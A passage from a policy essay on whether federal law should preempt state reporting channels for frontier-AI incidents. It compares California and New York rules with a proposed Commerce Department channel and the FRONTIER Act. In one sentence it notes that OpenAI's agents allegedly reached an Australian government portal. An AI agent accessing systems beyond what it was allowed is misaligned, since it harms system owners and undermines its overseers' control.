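The state channels will probably survive in the short term, because the current federal bills are about to lapse and the next Congress has yet to agree on a replacement. But the threat of preemption could still slow the states' work. An official may hesitate to hire a specialist for a program that Congress might end within a year, and a developer may put little effort into a form it expects to disappear.

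If an equal or stronger federal duty replaced the state ones, the states' definitions would largely survive. The June draft's core duties "largely mirror" the state frontier laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the FRONTIER Act repeats SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. This lends some support to the view that a modest first law can become the base for a stronger one. The expertise of state staff would be easier to lose. They could keep using it if they received copies of the reports or if Commerce hired them, but the bill provides for neither.

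Early warning would suffer most if Congress ended the state channels without replacing them. Congress came close to a version of this in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A federal law that preempted the state laws could have the same effect if nobody staffed the federal office meant to take over. California would keep its cybersecurity center, the reports already on file and general laws like those Bonta used against OpenAI. The state could still investigate a company after a disaster, but it would again depend on voluntary disclosures to learn of danger beforehand.

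### One national channel or several state ones

The best argument for a national channel is that these incidents do not stay within one state. OpenAI's agents, for example, allegedly reached an Australian government portal. An agency that sees every report can also notice when two companies have the same problem, and federal agencies have intelligence and law enforcement powers that Cal OES lacks. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

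Cost is a weaker argument for preempting state incident reporting than for preempting state AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and covers state AI laws of every kind. California and New York use the same definition of an incident and ask for the same four items. If each report took two hours, as NHTSA expects for car crashes, sending 80 reports a year to a second state would take 160 hours. The burden would grow if many more states required reports under different definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

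If there are several channels, another office may act on a warning that one office ignores. This matters because the White House opposed Utah's incident-reporting bill only months before members of Congress proposed making the Commerce Department the sole channel. States can also try different rules and compare the results. After a year or two, officials should be able to see whether New York's 72-hour reports are more useful than California's 15-day ones, but only if both duties last that long.

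A developer could instead file one report with the Commerce Department, which would immediately send copies to the states. Developers would have a single form and deadline, and a state could still act if federal officials did not. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this with its opt-in for attorneys general. A small amendment could add Cal OES and the DFS office to the list of recipients, which would give their staff reports to work on even if the states lost their own reporting requirements.
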